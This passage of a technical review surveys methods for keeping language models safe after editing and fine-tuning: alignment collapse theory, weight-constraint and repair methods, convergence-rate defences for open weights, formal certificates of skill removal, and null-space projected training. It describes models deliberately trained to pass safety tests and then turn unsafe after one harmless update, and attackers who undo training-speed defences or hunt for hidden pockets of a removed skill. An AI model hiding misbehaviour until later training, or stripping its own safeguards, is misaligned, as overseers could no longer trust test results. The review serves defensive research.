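They also analyse a linear image generator, in which one matrix W predicts the noise in a noisy image. They assume that erasure has made P_C W = 0, as a directional edit does, where P_C is the projection onto the erased concept's directions. They prove a lower bound on the component of the training gradient along those directions, and conclude that the concept must return to some degree if it overlaps with the directions of the fine-tuning gradients. But the bound depends on the smallest such overlap, so it is zero if any of those gradient directions is perpendicular to the concept.

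Under their assumptions, if the noise in the image has variance s in every direction, the average gradient along the erased directions is −2√s P_C, which doesn't depend on the fine-tuning images. The noise has a component in every direction, so a model trained to predict it learns to produce output in every direction again, including the erased ones. Fine-tuning therefore breaks the identity under these assumptions. This doesn't prove that the erased concept becomes recognisable again, and it doesn't explain why UCE did so much better than ESD.

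### A theory of collapsing safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a more general explanation of why harmless training damages safety. Their theory covers safety acquired by any means, including ordinary safety training, so it isn't specific to closed-form edits. They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. If all the weights together move by a small amount Δθ, the loss of safety is about

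½ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the answer probabilities respond to changes in the weights.

The theory has three conditions:

1. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions in weight space. A few eigenvalues of F are large, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. Fine-tuning initially avoids those directions. The gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component along them.
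3. The path of training bends towards them. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, then Hg has a component along the sensitive directions of size at least γ, after weighting by the square root of F.

After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about −tg + ½t²Hg. Only the second term has a component along the sensitive directions, so the weighted drift along them is about ½γt² or more. The safety loss is half the square of this drift, or about γ²t⁴/8 or more. Under this fourth-power law, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden failure.

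A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Let the safety loss be a²/2 and the fine-tuning loss be −b − ab, and start both weights at zero. At first, training increases only b, which grows roughly as t. But once b is positive, increasing a also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so a grows roughly as t²/2. The safety loss is then about t⁴/8, which is 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and 0.0002 at t = 0.2.

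However, the general proof has a gap. Its lower bound on the safety loss subtracts an error term proportional to t³, which is larger than any fixed multiple of t⁴ when t is small enough.

The gap matters because the safe region can curve along with the path of training. Suppose the safety loss in the example were instead ½(a − b²/2)². All three conditions would still hold at the start, with the same γ, but a and b²/2 would stay nearly equal as they grow, and the safety loss would be only about t⁸/128. An appendix adds a condition on how fast the sensitive directions may rotate, which could exclude such cases, but its proof has the same error term. Springer and colleagues therefore describe a plausible way for safety to fail but do not prove their claim that failure is inevitable.

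The theory also assumes that the original model is exactly optimal for safety, although a second appendix weakens this assumption. The theory treats training as smooth, continuous descent over a short time, and it doesn't cover training that projects every update away from the sensitive directions.

The experiments test only parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues confirmed that estimates of F have a few dominant eigenvalues, then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. They used F to score how far each weight change extended along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for datasets that damaged safety, with one exception. When they used LoRA, the score had no clear relation to the damage. They suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, or that predicting its effects requires the curvature term, which required too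 much computation to include. They didn't measure γ or test whether damage grows as the fourth power of time.

Fine-tuning did not reduce safety in every run. LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems raised the harmfulness of Qwen3 1.7B's answers from 1.24 to 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. The same kind of training left Llama 3.2 3B almost unchanged, at 1.10 compared with 1.11 before.

### Constraining later training

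One response is to limit how later training may change the weights. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, estimate an alignment direction by subtracting the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version. They then add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × (size of the update outside the alignment direction)²

One experiment tested the penalty by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat to classify news stories, using data in which between 0 and 20% of the examples were harmful. With the penalty, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of malicious requests on average, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the news task was about the same, at 83.8% and 83.3%. When 20% of the data was harmful, the penalty reduced unsafe answers from 46.8% to 6.0%.

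The penalty gives a modest guarantee before training starts. If the total loss is no higher at the end of training than at the start, λ times the squared size of the penalised part can't exceed the initial task loss. A larger λ therefore limits more tightly how far the weights can move outside the alignment direction. But a limit on the weights doesn't prove that the model will stay safe, and the direction itself is an estimate.

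The case for choosing this direction is also mostly experimental. Yang and colleagues report that harmful updates are almost orthogonal to it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random updates. Both are within half a degree of a right angle, as expected in a space with so many dimensions. The penalty may work partly by restricting most kinds of movement.

### Repairing the model afterwards

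Developers can also let training run freely and repair the result. *CSULoRA*, by Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), does this with a formula. It starts from the same difference between safety-trained and untrained weights, and finds the main input and output directions of that difference in each layer. It then splits the LoRA update into four parts, according to whether each part lies inside or outside those input and output directions. It keeps the part that lies inside both and multiplies each of the others by

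1 / (1 + E/E₀)

Here E is the squared norm of that part, and E₀ is the squared norm of the part inside both plus 5% of the total squared norm of all four parts. For example, if the part inside both has a squared norm of 1, the part outside both has 4, and the other two parts are zero, then E₀ = 1.25 and the formula multiplies the part outside both by 0.24.

For the chosen penalties, this result is provably the best compromise between staying close to the original update and reducing the suspect parts. E can't exceed 20 times E₀, so the multiplier is at least 1/21 and the formula never removes those parts completely. A final step reduces the result to the adapter's original rank, which can alter it slightly.

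In the experiments, 5% of the fine-tuning data was unsafe. LoRA training on this data raised Llama 3.2 3B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 2.7% to 60.6%, and the repair lowered it to 1.7%. The model's score for following ordinary instructions was 73.6% before training, 83.0% after and 79.2% after the repair. For Gemma 3 4B, the repair reduced compliance with harmful requests from 48.9% to 1.4% and slightly improved the instruction score. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues identified refusals by searching for common phrases, so some answers could have been misclassified because of their wording.

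A gradient-based repair can work just as well. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned damaged models on a single example, a refusal to help someone bypass security checks. They chose the example from 256 candidates using an optimisation procedure. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each of three models answered.

| Model | Original | After training on 100 harmful examples | After the one-example repair |
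|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The repair also worked after fine-tuning on harmless data. Training Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries had raised the rate to 18.5%, and the repair reduced it to zero without lowering the model's query-writing score. Zhang and colleagues explain this by showing that the gradients from safety examples lie mostly in a few directions, which are nearly opposite to the directions of the gradients from harmful examples.

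All three methods have good test results, but none comes with a proof about the model's answers. The two repairs would also have to be run again after any further training.

### Can a developer make unwanted training slow?

A developer who releases a model's weights can't control later training, but might be able to make it slower. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is possible in some settings. Training speed depends on the curvature of the loss, and a developer can change that curvature without changing the model's outputs. The paper's method does this with a single calculation on the weights, so it is also a kind of analytic edit.

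The guarantee applies when someone fine-tunes the model in the usual way. Rosati and colleagues prove that a person who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training by accepting a larger model. In their experiments, the computation this required grew only logarithmically with the defence's strength. This limitation applies to a broad class of defences that control training speed, including theirs. Such a defence can therefore help to prevent accidental damage, but it isn't secure against a determined and well-informed opponent. It also slows useful training, because it doesn't distinguish useful training from harmful training.

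### Can tests predict what an update will do?

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing only a model's inputs and outputs before an update can't guarantee how it will behave afterwards, even with unlimited questions. Two models can give identical answers to every question, yet one can stay safe after a single training step while the other becomes unsafe. Under mild technical conditions, this holds for any training data, including harmless data.

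This is possible because different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training. For example, a model that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ gives an output equal to its input whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). One gradient descent step of size 0.01 on the input 1, where the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to the output, changes (1, 1) to (0.99, 0.99), so the output for that input falls to about 0.98. The same step changes (10, 0.1) to (9.999, 0), so the output falls to 0.

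Bakman and colleagues also deliberately trained language models to pass standard tests of safety, privacy or honesty and then fail after one harmless update. This proves that such models can exist, but doesn't show that ordinary training produces them or how common they are. They also prove that the amount of hidden misbehaviour can grow with the number of parameters, and in their experiments larger models could hide more.

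The theorem doesn't rule out checks that use the weights. A developer with access to them can recompute dᵀ(W′ + δ) after every update, or apply a proposed update to a copy and test it before release. Either check covers only the update it was run on.

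## Can a behaviour be proved absent for every input?

An identity such as dᵀW′ = 0 describes one layer, and a test covers only the prompts tried. A behavioural certificate is a proof that a finished model's output meets a specification for every input in a stated region. Researchers can produce such proofs for small networks, and some methods compute an edit and its proof together.

The specification, such as "this output is at most zero", has to be precise enough for a computer to check. The region is usually a box, meaning each entry of the input vector can vary between two limits. A program called a solver or verifier then tries to show that the region contains no counterexample.

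### Exact solving and bound propagation

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.6

Suppose the unwanted behaviour occurs whenever y is above zero. An exact solver splits each ReLU into its two cases, on and off. The first ReLU is always on because x is never negative. If x is at most 0.5, the second is off and y = x − 0.6, which is at most −0.1. If x is above 0.5, the second is on and y = −0.1. Since y is negative in both cases, the behaviour never occurs.

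With enough time, an exact solver always gives the right answer, with a counterexample when the claim is false. But each ReLU that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so twenty can produce about a million, and a single layer of a language model has thousands of neurons. The method also can't handle softmax or layer normalisation exactly, because exponentials and divisions don't split into linear cases.

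Bound propagation avoids the cases by carrying limits through the network layer by layer. The crudest form uses only the fact that the first ReLU is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 0.4. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because no single x gives both of those values. A better form bounds each ReLU by a straight line. Since ReLU(x − 0.5) is never less than x − 0.5, y is at most x − (x − 0.5) − 0.6 = −0.1, which proves the claim. The flat line at zero is also a valid lower bound for that ReLU, but using it gives 0.4 again. Because its bounds are always valid, bound propagation never certifies a false claim, but it can fail to certify a true one if the bounds are loose.

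Because of this looseness, even the tightest method of bounding each neuron separately usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than exact solving does, according to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness. Researchers used to work out the lines by hand for every activation function. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, automate this step and verify up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

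Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both vary. If q and k lie between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and also at most k. For q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09, so k is a much tighter bound than q. Always taking the smaller bound would be more precise, but the result is only piecewise linear, and the number of pieces grows exponentially as the bounds pass through the network. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, find better linear compromises between the two bounds. They tested the method on small sentiment classifiers and TinyBERT, so transformer verification is still far from handling current language models.

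### Repairs with a proof

A solver can also help choose the edit. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, compute the smallest change to one layer that makes a network meet a specification.

In one of the paper's examples, a network's output for positive inputs is −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), and it should stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. At x = 1 the output is −1, which is too low. The output follows a straight line on each side of x = 1, so if it is in range at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, it is in range for every x between them. Reducing the first ReLU's input weight from 1 to 0.8 gives −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at those points, which proves that the edited network meets the requirement. No smaller change to the layer would work.

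The argument requires the bend to stay at x = 1, but changing a weight can move a bend. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore use two copies of the network. The original copy determines which ReLUs are on, and the edited copy computes the values. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer in the edited copy. Solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, can find the smallest change to that layer that works or prove that none does. Fine-tuning can't prove that no change works, because a run may fail only because it needed different settings.

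For a list of individual inputs, the method works with almost any activation function. For whole regions, the method needs piecewise linear functions such as ReLU and must find every bend, which Sotoudeh and Thakur do only for regions of one or two dimensions. The second copy doubles the number of parameters. Fu and Li (2021) object in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that the repaired network's output can jump at a bend, and that a repair can change outputs far from the error.

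Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network. The patch is active almost only in the region around the faulty input where the original network is linear. According to their theorems, the repair always works, outputs don't change in regions that don't touch the repaired one, and neighbouring regions don't go from correct to incorrect.

The worked example in the REASSURE paper contains an error that a solver would catch. The output of a two-input network should lie between 0 and 2, but in the faulty region it equals 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). The published patch adds −½x₁ − ½x₂, which lowers the output to 2 at (1, 1) but also lowers it from 0 to −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4), another corner of the same region. Adding ½ − ½x₁ − x₂ instead keeps all four corners in range. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks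 using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, note that later work showed the method itself to be unsound and incomplete, contrary to its theorems.

REASSURE preserved other behaviour well in Fu and Li's tests. When they repaired a network's errors on 100 images of handwritten digits, test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same images lowered it to 81.9%. But the 100 images came from the test set of 10,000, so they account for the whole gain. The patches apparently corrected almost no other errors, because each repair is confined so tightly.

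### Provable edits to larger networks

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a second copy by changing the existing weights. The method works on regions described by their corners, which still limits it to simple regions, since an n-dimensional box has 2ⁿ corners.

Tao and Thakur's PREPARED avoids listing the box's corners by combining bound propagation with a linear program. If an input x lies between l and u, and w is a weight still to be chosen, then wx is at most the larger of lw and uw. The program can express this as two linear constraints on w. Repeating this step through the network turns "the output stays in range for every input in the box" into linear constraints on the edit. Any edit that satisfies them is proved to keep the output in range, but the bounds are conservative, so the program may miss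 a smaller edit. To keep the constraints linear, PREPARED changes only the weights of the first editable layer and the constants of later layers.

PREPARED solved all 423 single-property problems from a verification competition, taking at most 45 seconds for each. Fine-tuning with a verifier to check the result solved 185 within ten minutes each. Tao and Thakur also edited a 12-layer BERT sentiment classifier so that its classifications of 66 sentences provably stayed correct within a tiny region around each sentence, where every entry of the embedding could move by up to 0.0001. The verifier had certified 60 of these sentences before the edit. Test accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 83.5%.

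*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits the layer just before the final classification layer in BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. The method treats the effect of a weight change as linear, solves for a small change that corrects a list of errors, and repeats until the actual network gets every listed input right. It also protects a second list of inputs that the network already got right. For DistilBERT on film reviews, it corrected all 108 listed errors and kept all 800 protected answers, though two of those answers fell slightly short of the required margin because the linear approximation isn't exact.

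Fine-tuning the whole model also corrected all 108 errors, and anyone can confirm either result by running the inputs. Unlike fine-tuning, WARP certifies a radius around each repaired input, but the radius applies to the vector entering the edited layer, so it doesn't directly show which changes to the text are safe. WARP generalised better to new adversarial inputs, with 69.0% correct compared with 50.2% after full fine-tuning. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 91.4% with WARP and to 93.6% with fine-tuning.

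*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) applies provable edits to language models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The edits constrain how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and only at listed inputs. They can make a model's apparent reasons for a verdict match a reference, but they don't exclude a behaviour throughout a region of inputs.

### Certifying that a skill is gone

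Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, use verification to check directly whether an edit removes one skill and keeps another. BlockCert, an earlier certificate for edits, only bounds how much outputs change on a fixed set of prompts.

Their networks have a separate output for each skill, and a skill is active when its output is above zero. Their definitions are:

- Removal of skill A over a region means that A's output is at most zero for every input there, although it was above zero for all of them before the edit.
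- Preservation of skill B means that B's output stays above zero throughout the region where B should be active, and at most zero throughout the region where it shouldn't.
- The certified radius is how far one can push out every side of a region, within the allowed inputs, before the claim fails.

An exact solver can prove removal within a region by showing that no input there makes A's output positive. Binary search on the region's size then narrows the gap between the largest size that passes and the smallest that fails. The solver can also certify several regions separately, and the combined result covers every input in any of them.

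Uddin and colleagues repeat their main proofs with a safety margin of at least 10⁻⁹ to allow for rounding, which changes these models' outputs by only about 10⁻¹³. A model running in a 16-bit format would need a much larger margin.

### Why passing tests doesn't prove removal

Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite set of tests that checks only a network's outputs can establish that a skill has been removed. For any such set, they construct a network and an edit such that the edited network passes every test for the removal of skill A, and a solver confirms that skill B is intact, yet A survives in part of the region. That part can be arbitrarily small.

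The tests use only finitely many values of the first input, x₀, so some gap between neighbouring values contains no tests. Let c be a point in the gap, and choose w small enough that c − w and c + w also lie in the gap. Three ReLUs can then form a tent:

β × [ReLU(x₀ − (c − w)) − 2ReLU(x₀ − c) + ReLU(x₀ − (c + w))]

The tent is zero up to c − w, rises to βw at c, and returns to zero at c + w. The three slopes then cancel, so it stays at zero. The construction adds this tent to A's output and subtracts the constant βw/2. Once the edit has disabled A's main pathway, the output is −βw/2 on every test but positive wherever x₀ is within w/2 of c.

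In the version they built, neighbouring tests are 0.002 apart and A remains in a band 0.0006 wide. The tent is 0.6 high, so A's output is −0.3 at every test and 0.3 at the peak. A grid of 40,401 points and 300 random inputs all missed the band, but the solver found an input inside it.

Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help if the procedure is deterministic. One can run the procedure on a model from which the skill is gone, note the inputs it tries, and add a tent between them. The answers stay the same, so the procedure has to approve the altered model too. This result applies to the model as it stands, unlike Bakman and colleagues' theorem, which is about later updates. It applies equally to fine-tuned models, because a tester who sees only outputs can't tell which method produced the weights.

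Ordinary training can create such pockets without anyone designing them. Among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, Uddin and colleagues found three edits that the solver refuted even though they had passed a full grid, 1,000 random inputs and the preservation checks. They found none among 160 networks with two or three inputs. Each surviving pocket probably filled less than 1.5 millionths of the input space, so such failures may matter little for accidental misuse but much more if an attacker searches for them.

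The theorem doesn't rule out other kinds of testing, such as random sampling. If m inputs drawn uniformly at random from the region all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that the skill survives in less than about 3/m of it. This limits how common failures are but doesn't show that there are none.

A tester who can see the weights may also be able to turn a finite grid into a proof. The tent's slope is 0.6/0.0006 = 1,000, so if the output is −0.3 at one test, it can't rise above zero within 0.0003 of that test. Tests at most 0.0006 apart that all returned −0.3 would therefore rule out the band. But the number of grid points multiplies with each additional input variable, so this is practical only for very small networks.

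The theorem also depends on a continuous region. A language model accepts only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and testing them all would show whether the behaviour is absent. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, which is too many to test.

### Ablation and steering

Uddin and colleagues distinguish ablation, which sets a neuron's input weights and constant to zero, from steering, which adds a fixed vector to the neurons' inputs. This kind of steering only changes constants stored in the network, so both are analytic edits.

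In a network with one hidden layer, steering subtracts a dose s from the input z of each neuron to be suppressed. The neuron then outputs ReLU(z − s), whereas ablation would make it output zero. If s is at least the largest value z can take in any of these neurons, the two edits are identical and have the same certificates. At smaller doses, some of the skill may remain.

A larger dose isn't always safer. Suppose three neurons have constant inputs of 1, 2 and 3, and skill A's output is 4 times the first neuron, minus 4 times the second, plus 2 times the third, minus 1. The output starts at 1, so the skill is active. A dose of 1 lowers it to −1 and removes the skill. A dose of 2 brings it back to 1 because it also silences the second neuron, which had been lowering the output. A dose of 3 silences all three neurons and removes the skill again. A larger dose can't restore the skill if every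 suppressed neuron raises A's output.

Steering with a more general vector can also damage skill B. For a given input, B's output changes in proportion to the dose until some steered neuron switches on or off. If B doesn't depend on any steered neuron, its output doesn't change. Uddin and colleagues tested the common method of steering along the difference between two average activations. In a small network that kept the two skills separate, B's certified radius fell from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at a dose of 4 and to 0.0656 at a dose of 16. Ablation didn't change the radius. In a small transformer, no dose they tried both removed A and preserved B.

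The paper's theorem suggests that the choice of neurons matters more than the type of edit, although the paper describes this as a division between surgical edits and steering. Steering that targets the right neurons strongly enough computes the same function as ablation, and ablating neurons that B uses can harm B. The theorem covers only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, whatever steering leaves behind passes through further nonlinear steps.

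### The radii reached

The table gives the certified radii for five of their models. For the transformers, the radius measures how much each entry of the token embeddings may change.

| Model | Method | Removal of A | Preservation of B, before the edit | Preservation of B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 hidden neurons | Exact | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 | 0.0996 |
| Three inputs, two hidden layers | Exact | at least 0.5 | 0.0938 | 0.0742 |
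| Transformer with threshold gates, vectors of 8 entries | Exact | 0.0156 | 0.0344 | 0.0125 |
| Transformer for modular addition, vectors of 8 entries | Exact | at least 0.05 | – | at least 0.002 |
| Two-layer softmax transformer, vectors of 64 entries | Bounds | at least 0.0091 | – | at least 0.0079 |

The transformer with threshold gates replaces softmax with a piecewise linear step that the solver can handle. Ablating an attention head and three MLP neurons removed its skill A. Skill B survived for every input, but its certified radius shrank to about a third of its previous size, which an accuracy test might not reveal.

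The proof for this model covers every token sequence of the permitted length. Checking each choice of tokens separately took too long at every size tested, so Uddin and colleagues let each token be any weighted mixture of the real ones. These mixtures include the real tokens, so a proof for all mixtures also holds for all prompts.

Exact solving became too slow even at small sizes. A single proof took 230 seconds with vectors of 8 entries, one attention head and six tokens. With 12 entries per vector, the solver didn't finish within the five-minute limit. For comparison, the vectors in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries.

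The softmax transformer, the most realistic architecture tested, needed bound propagation, so its radii are only lower limits. Uddin and colleagues also searched for violations, and the removal claim first failed at a radius of 0.03, so the true limit lies between 0.0091 and 0.03. They found no separate set of heads and neurons responsible for skill A in this model, so they removed the skill by blocking attention at particular positions, which is not an ordinary change to the weights.

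A model can also still respond to the information behind a skill after the skill's removal is certified. Uddin and colleagues measured how far A's output could move when only the input that should trigger it varied. In a small network that mixed the two skills, the edit provably removed A, but this influence fell only from 63 to 10. The output still responded to the input, although it never crossed zero. In the transformer with threshold gates, the influence fell to exactly zero, which is a stronger guarantee.

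### From regions to meanings and harms

A region of vectors may not correspond to a set of prompts with similar meanings. In the softmax transformer, replacing one token with another moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius for removal. The certified region around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt, so the certificate rules out the behaviour under small disturbances to the embedding but doesn't cover even a single changed word. A region large enough to include every paraphrase would also include many unrelated prompts, for which the specification might be wrong.

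The skills were also unusually easy to define. One was detecting whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks, and another was addition modulo 5. A computer can decide the right answer for both. It is much harder to define whether a model's reply gives meaningful help with a weapon or manipulates a user, and people disagree about particular cases. Tao and Thakur mention chatbot safety as a property that may be difficult or impossible to specify formally. A trained classifier could serve as the specification, but a solver would then prove only that the classifier never flags the output, and the classifier can be wrong.

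To check any specified property, the solver needs only the finished weights and the region, whether the weights came from a formula, a linear program or gradient descent. In one experiment, Tao and Thakur tried to make an image classifier provably robust around 50 foggy images that it had misclassified. PREPARED and three kinds of fine-tuning all succeeded on all 50, and a verifier confirmed each result. Overall accuracy fell less with PREPARED, from 79.2% to 75.3%, than with fine-tuning, which lowered it to between 57.1% and 73.6%.

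## Can gradient training carry the same guarantees?

Gradient training can satisfy ΔK₀ = 0 exactly, provided that the constraint applies to the weight change itself. Take a projector P with PK₀ = 0, such as the one AlphaEdit builds, and multiply every gradient by it. If Gₜ is the gradient at step t and η is the step size, the total change after T steps is

Δ = −η(G₁P + G₂P + … + G_TP) = −η(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T)P

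so ΔK₀ = 0 however many steps the training takes. The proof uses nothing about the gradients, which can come from any loss and any data in any order. Momentum, which mixes each gradient with earlier ones, doesn't matter either, since it only adds more multiples of P.

In the running example, the protected key is (1, 0), the new key is k = (0.6, 0.8), and P keeps only the second entry. Suppose we start from Δ = 0 and take projected gradient steps of size 1 to reduce ½‖Δk − r‖².

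| Step | Δ | Share of r that k receives | Change for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r(0, 0.80) | 64% | 0 |
| 2 | r(0, 1.09) | 87% | 0 |
| 3 | r(0, 1.19) | 95% | 0 |
| Closed form | r(0, 1.25) | 100% | 0 |

Projected training approaches the closed-form edit, and from the first step it exactly preserves the edited matrix's outputs for the protected keys. If the projection P removes only the span of the protected keys K₀, every weight change Δ with ΔK₀ = 0 also satisfies Δ = ΔP. Projected training can therefore in principle reach any edit that a formula could produce under the same constraint.

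### What breaks the identity

The proof requires each step to change the weights by a multiple of P, and ordinary training often doesn't do this. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Because Adam rescales each weight's update separately, it can change the weights in protected directions even if the gradient was projected first.

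For example, if the protected key is (0.6, −0.8) and one row of the projected gradient is (0.8, 0.6), their dot product is zero. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, here −η(1, 1), which changes the protected output by 0.2η. Projecting Adam's step instead of the gradient gives −η(1.12, 0.84), which leaves the protected output unchanged.

*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training a small Qwen2.5 model for 60 steps on eight easy completions, such as "The capital of France is". Its method, Subspace Tuning, protects the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly, instead of a sample of keys. In this experiment, it protected 99% of the directions.

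| What they projected | Weight change in protected directions | Rise in prediction error on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| Adam's step | 0% | 0.13 |
| Both | 0% | 3.28 |

All four runs learned the task. The last two satisfied the same constraint exactly, but one caused far more forgetting than the other, so the constraint alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

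Adam can also undo the protection when projection is partial. If a method removes a share α of the gradient along a protected direction, Adam's estimate of the gradient's size there shrinks too. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu et al., 2026) shows in a simplified one-direction model that this multiplies the effective step size by about 1/(1 − α). Halving the gradient therefore doubles the step size, which cancels the protection. The measured factor was 2.14, close to the predicted 2. In a difficult test with eight successive subject areas, four projection methods scored 12.5 to 12.8 for forgetting, barely better than the 13.2 of unprotected training.

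An editor can avoid these problems by writing the layer's weights as W + MP and training only M. The change MP then maps every protected key to zero, whatever values M takes. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar design that trains a small matrix between two frozen ones, but it takes the permitted directions from the model's weights rather than from protected keys.

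Weight decay breaks the identity when it acts on W itself. It multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the decay rate, so after T steps the protected outputs are multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ even if every gradient step was perfectly projected. The effect is often tiny. With a step size of one millionth and a decay rate of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink the outputs by 0.01%.

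Changing the projector during training can also break the identity. If a run uses P₁ and then P₂, the second stage disturbs the original keys unless P₂K₀ = 0 too. EvoEdit's projectors meet this condition without a threshold because each one only removes directions from the previous one. Subspace Tuning can optionally recompute its protected directions from the current weights, which can leave some of the original directions unprotected. Chavan and colleagues found that doing this every ten steps improved learning of the new task but typically lowered general test scores by another three to five points.

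Finally, the protected keys move when earlier layers change. The argument for protecting a short list of prompts also holds for training, as long as every trained matrix has its own exact projector and everything else that could affect those prompts, such as normalisation scales, stays frozen. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025), for example, keeps the biases of its trained layers fixed.

### Safety training in a null space

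*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEdit's constraint to reinforcement learning. Its method, NSPO, has a model answer potentially harmful requests, uses a safety classifier to reward the answers, and multiplies the resulting gradients by a projector. The protected keys come from 1,000 examples of general instructions, mathematics and programming.

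They prove three things about a projected gradient GP:

- A plain gradient step leaves the layer's outputs for the protected keys unchanged.
- The projection never increases the gradient's spectral norm.
- Some positive step size exists for which the step doesn't increase the safety loss.

The third result holds because the inner product of G and GP is ‖GP‖², which is never negative. The result doesn't guarantee much progress, since GP may be small or zero.

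The table compares NSPO on Llama 3 8B with DPO trained on safety labels and with BFPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness together. The first three columns give the percentage of harmful answers, each on a different set of requests. The others give scores for general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions.

| Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | ALERT | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
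|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 34.2 | 3.8 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 96.2 |
| DPO | 5.7 | 14.8 | 3.3 | 57.8 | 62.6 | 93.6 |
| BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 7.2 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 97.2 |
| NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 1.0 | 63.6 | 76.4 | 93.2 |

NSPO made the model much safer while mostly preserving its abilities, and it used 40% of the safety data the other methods had. On Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced harmful answers on HarmBench from 13.8% to 0.5%, and the GSM8K score barely changed. The protected sample included GSM8K problems, so that score is weak evidence about subjects outside the sample. On Llama 3, scores on two harder problem sets from outside the sample each fell by 0.7 points.

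These results don't follow from the identity. Niu and colleagues take the identity to mean that training leaves general abilities intact, but they treat eigenvalues up to 0.0005 as zero, so the null space is approximate, and their proof assumes plain gradient steps. In their plots, the model's activations for general prompts shifted about as much as they did after ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. As the algebra would suggest, larger protected samples preserved general abilities better but made the safety training less effective, because they left a smaller null space.

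### Preserving a loss to first order

A constraint can protect a loss instead of a layer's outputs. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose a few reference losses, such as the error on helpful or truthful answers, and compute the gradient gᵢ of each with respect to all the weights. A small weight change Δθ alters reference loss i by about gᵢᵀΔθ. Their method, OGPSA, removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in the span of the gᵢ, so gᵢᵀΔθ is zero for every reference loss. They prove that the remaining direction reduces the safety loss faster than any other direction that satisfies the constraints.

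This guarantee is weaker than ΔK₀ = 0 because it ignores the curvature of the loss. For example, if the reference loss is (a² + b²)/2 and the weights are a = 1 and b = 0, the gradient is (1, 0), so the constraint allows any change to b. Moving b by 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.005, but moving it by 1 doubles the loss from 0.5 to 1. The identity ΔK₀ = 0 holds for changes of any size. Sun, Zhang and colleagues say that their guarantee holds only locally and only for the chosen losses, and that it doesn't ensure other abilities survive.

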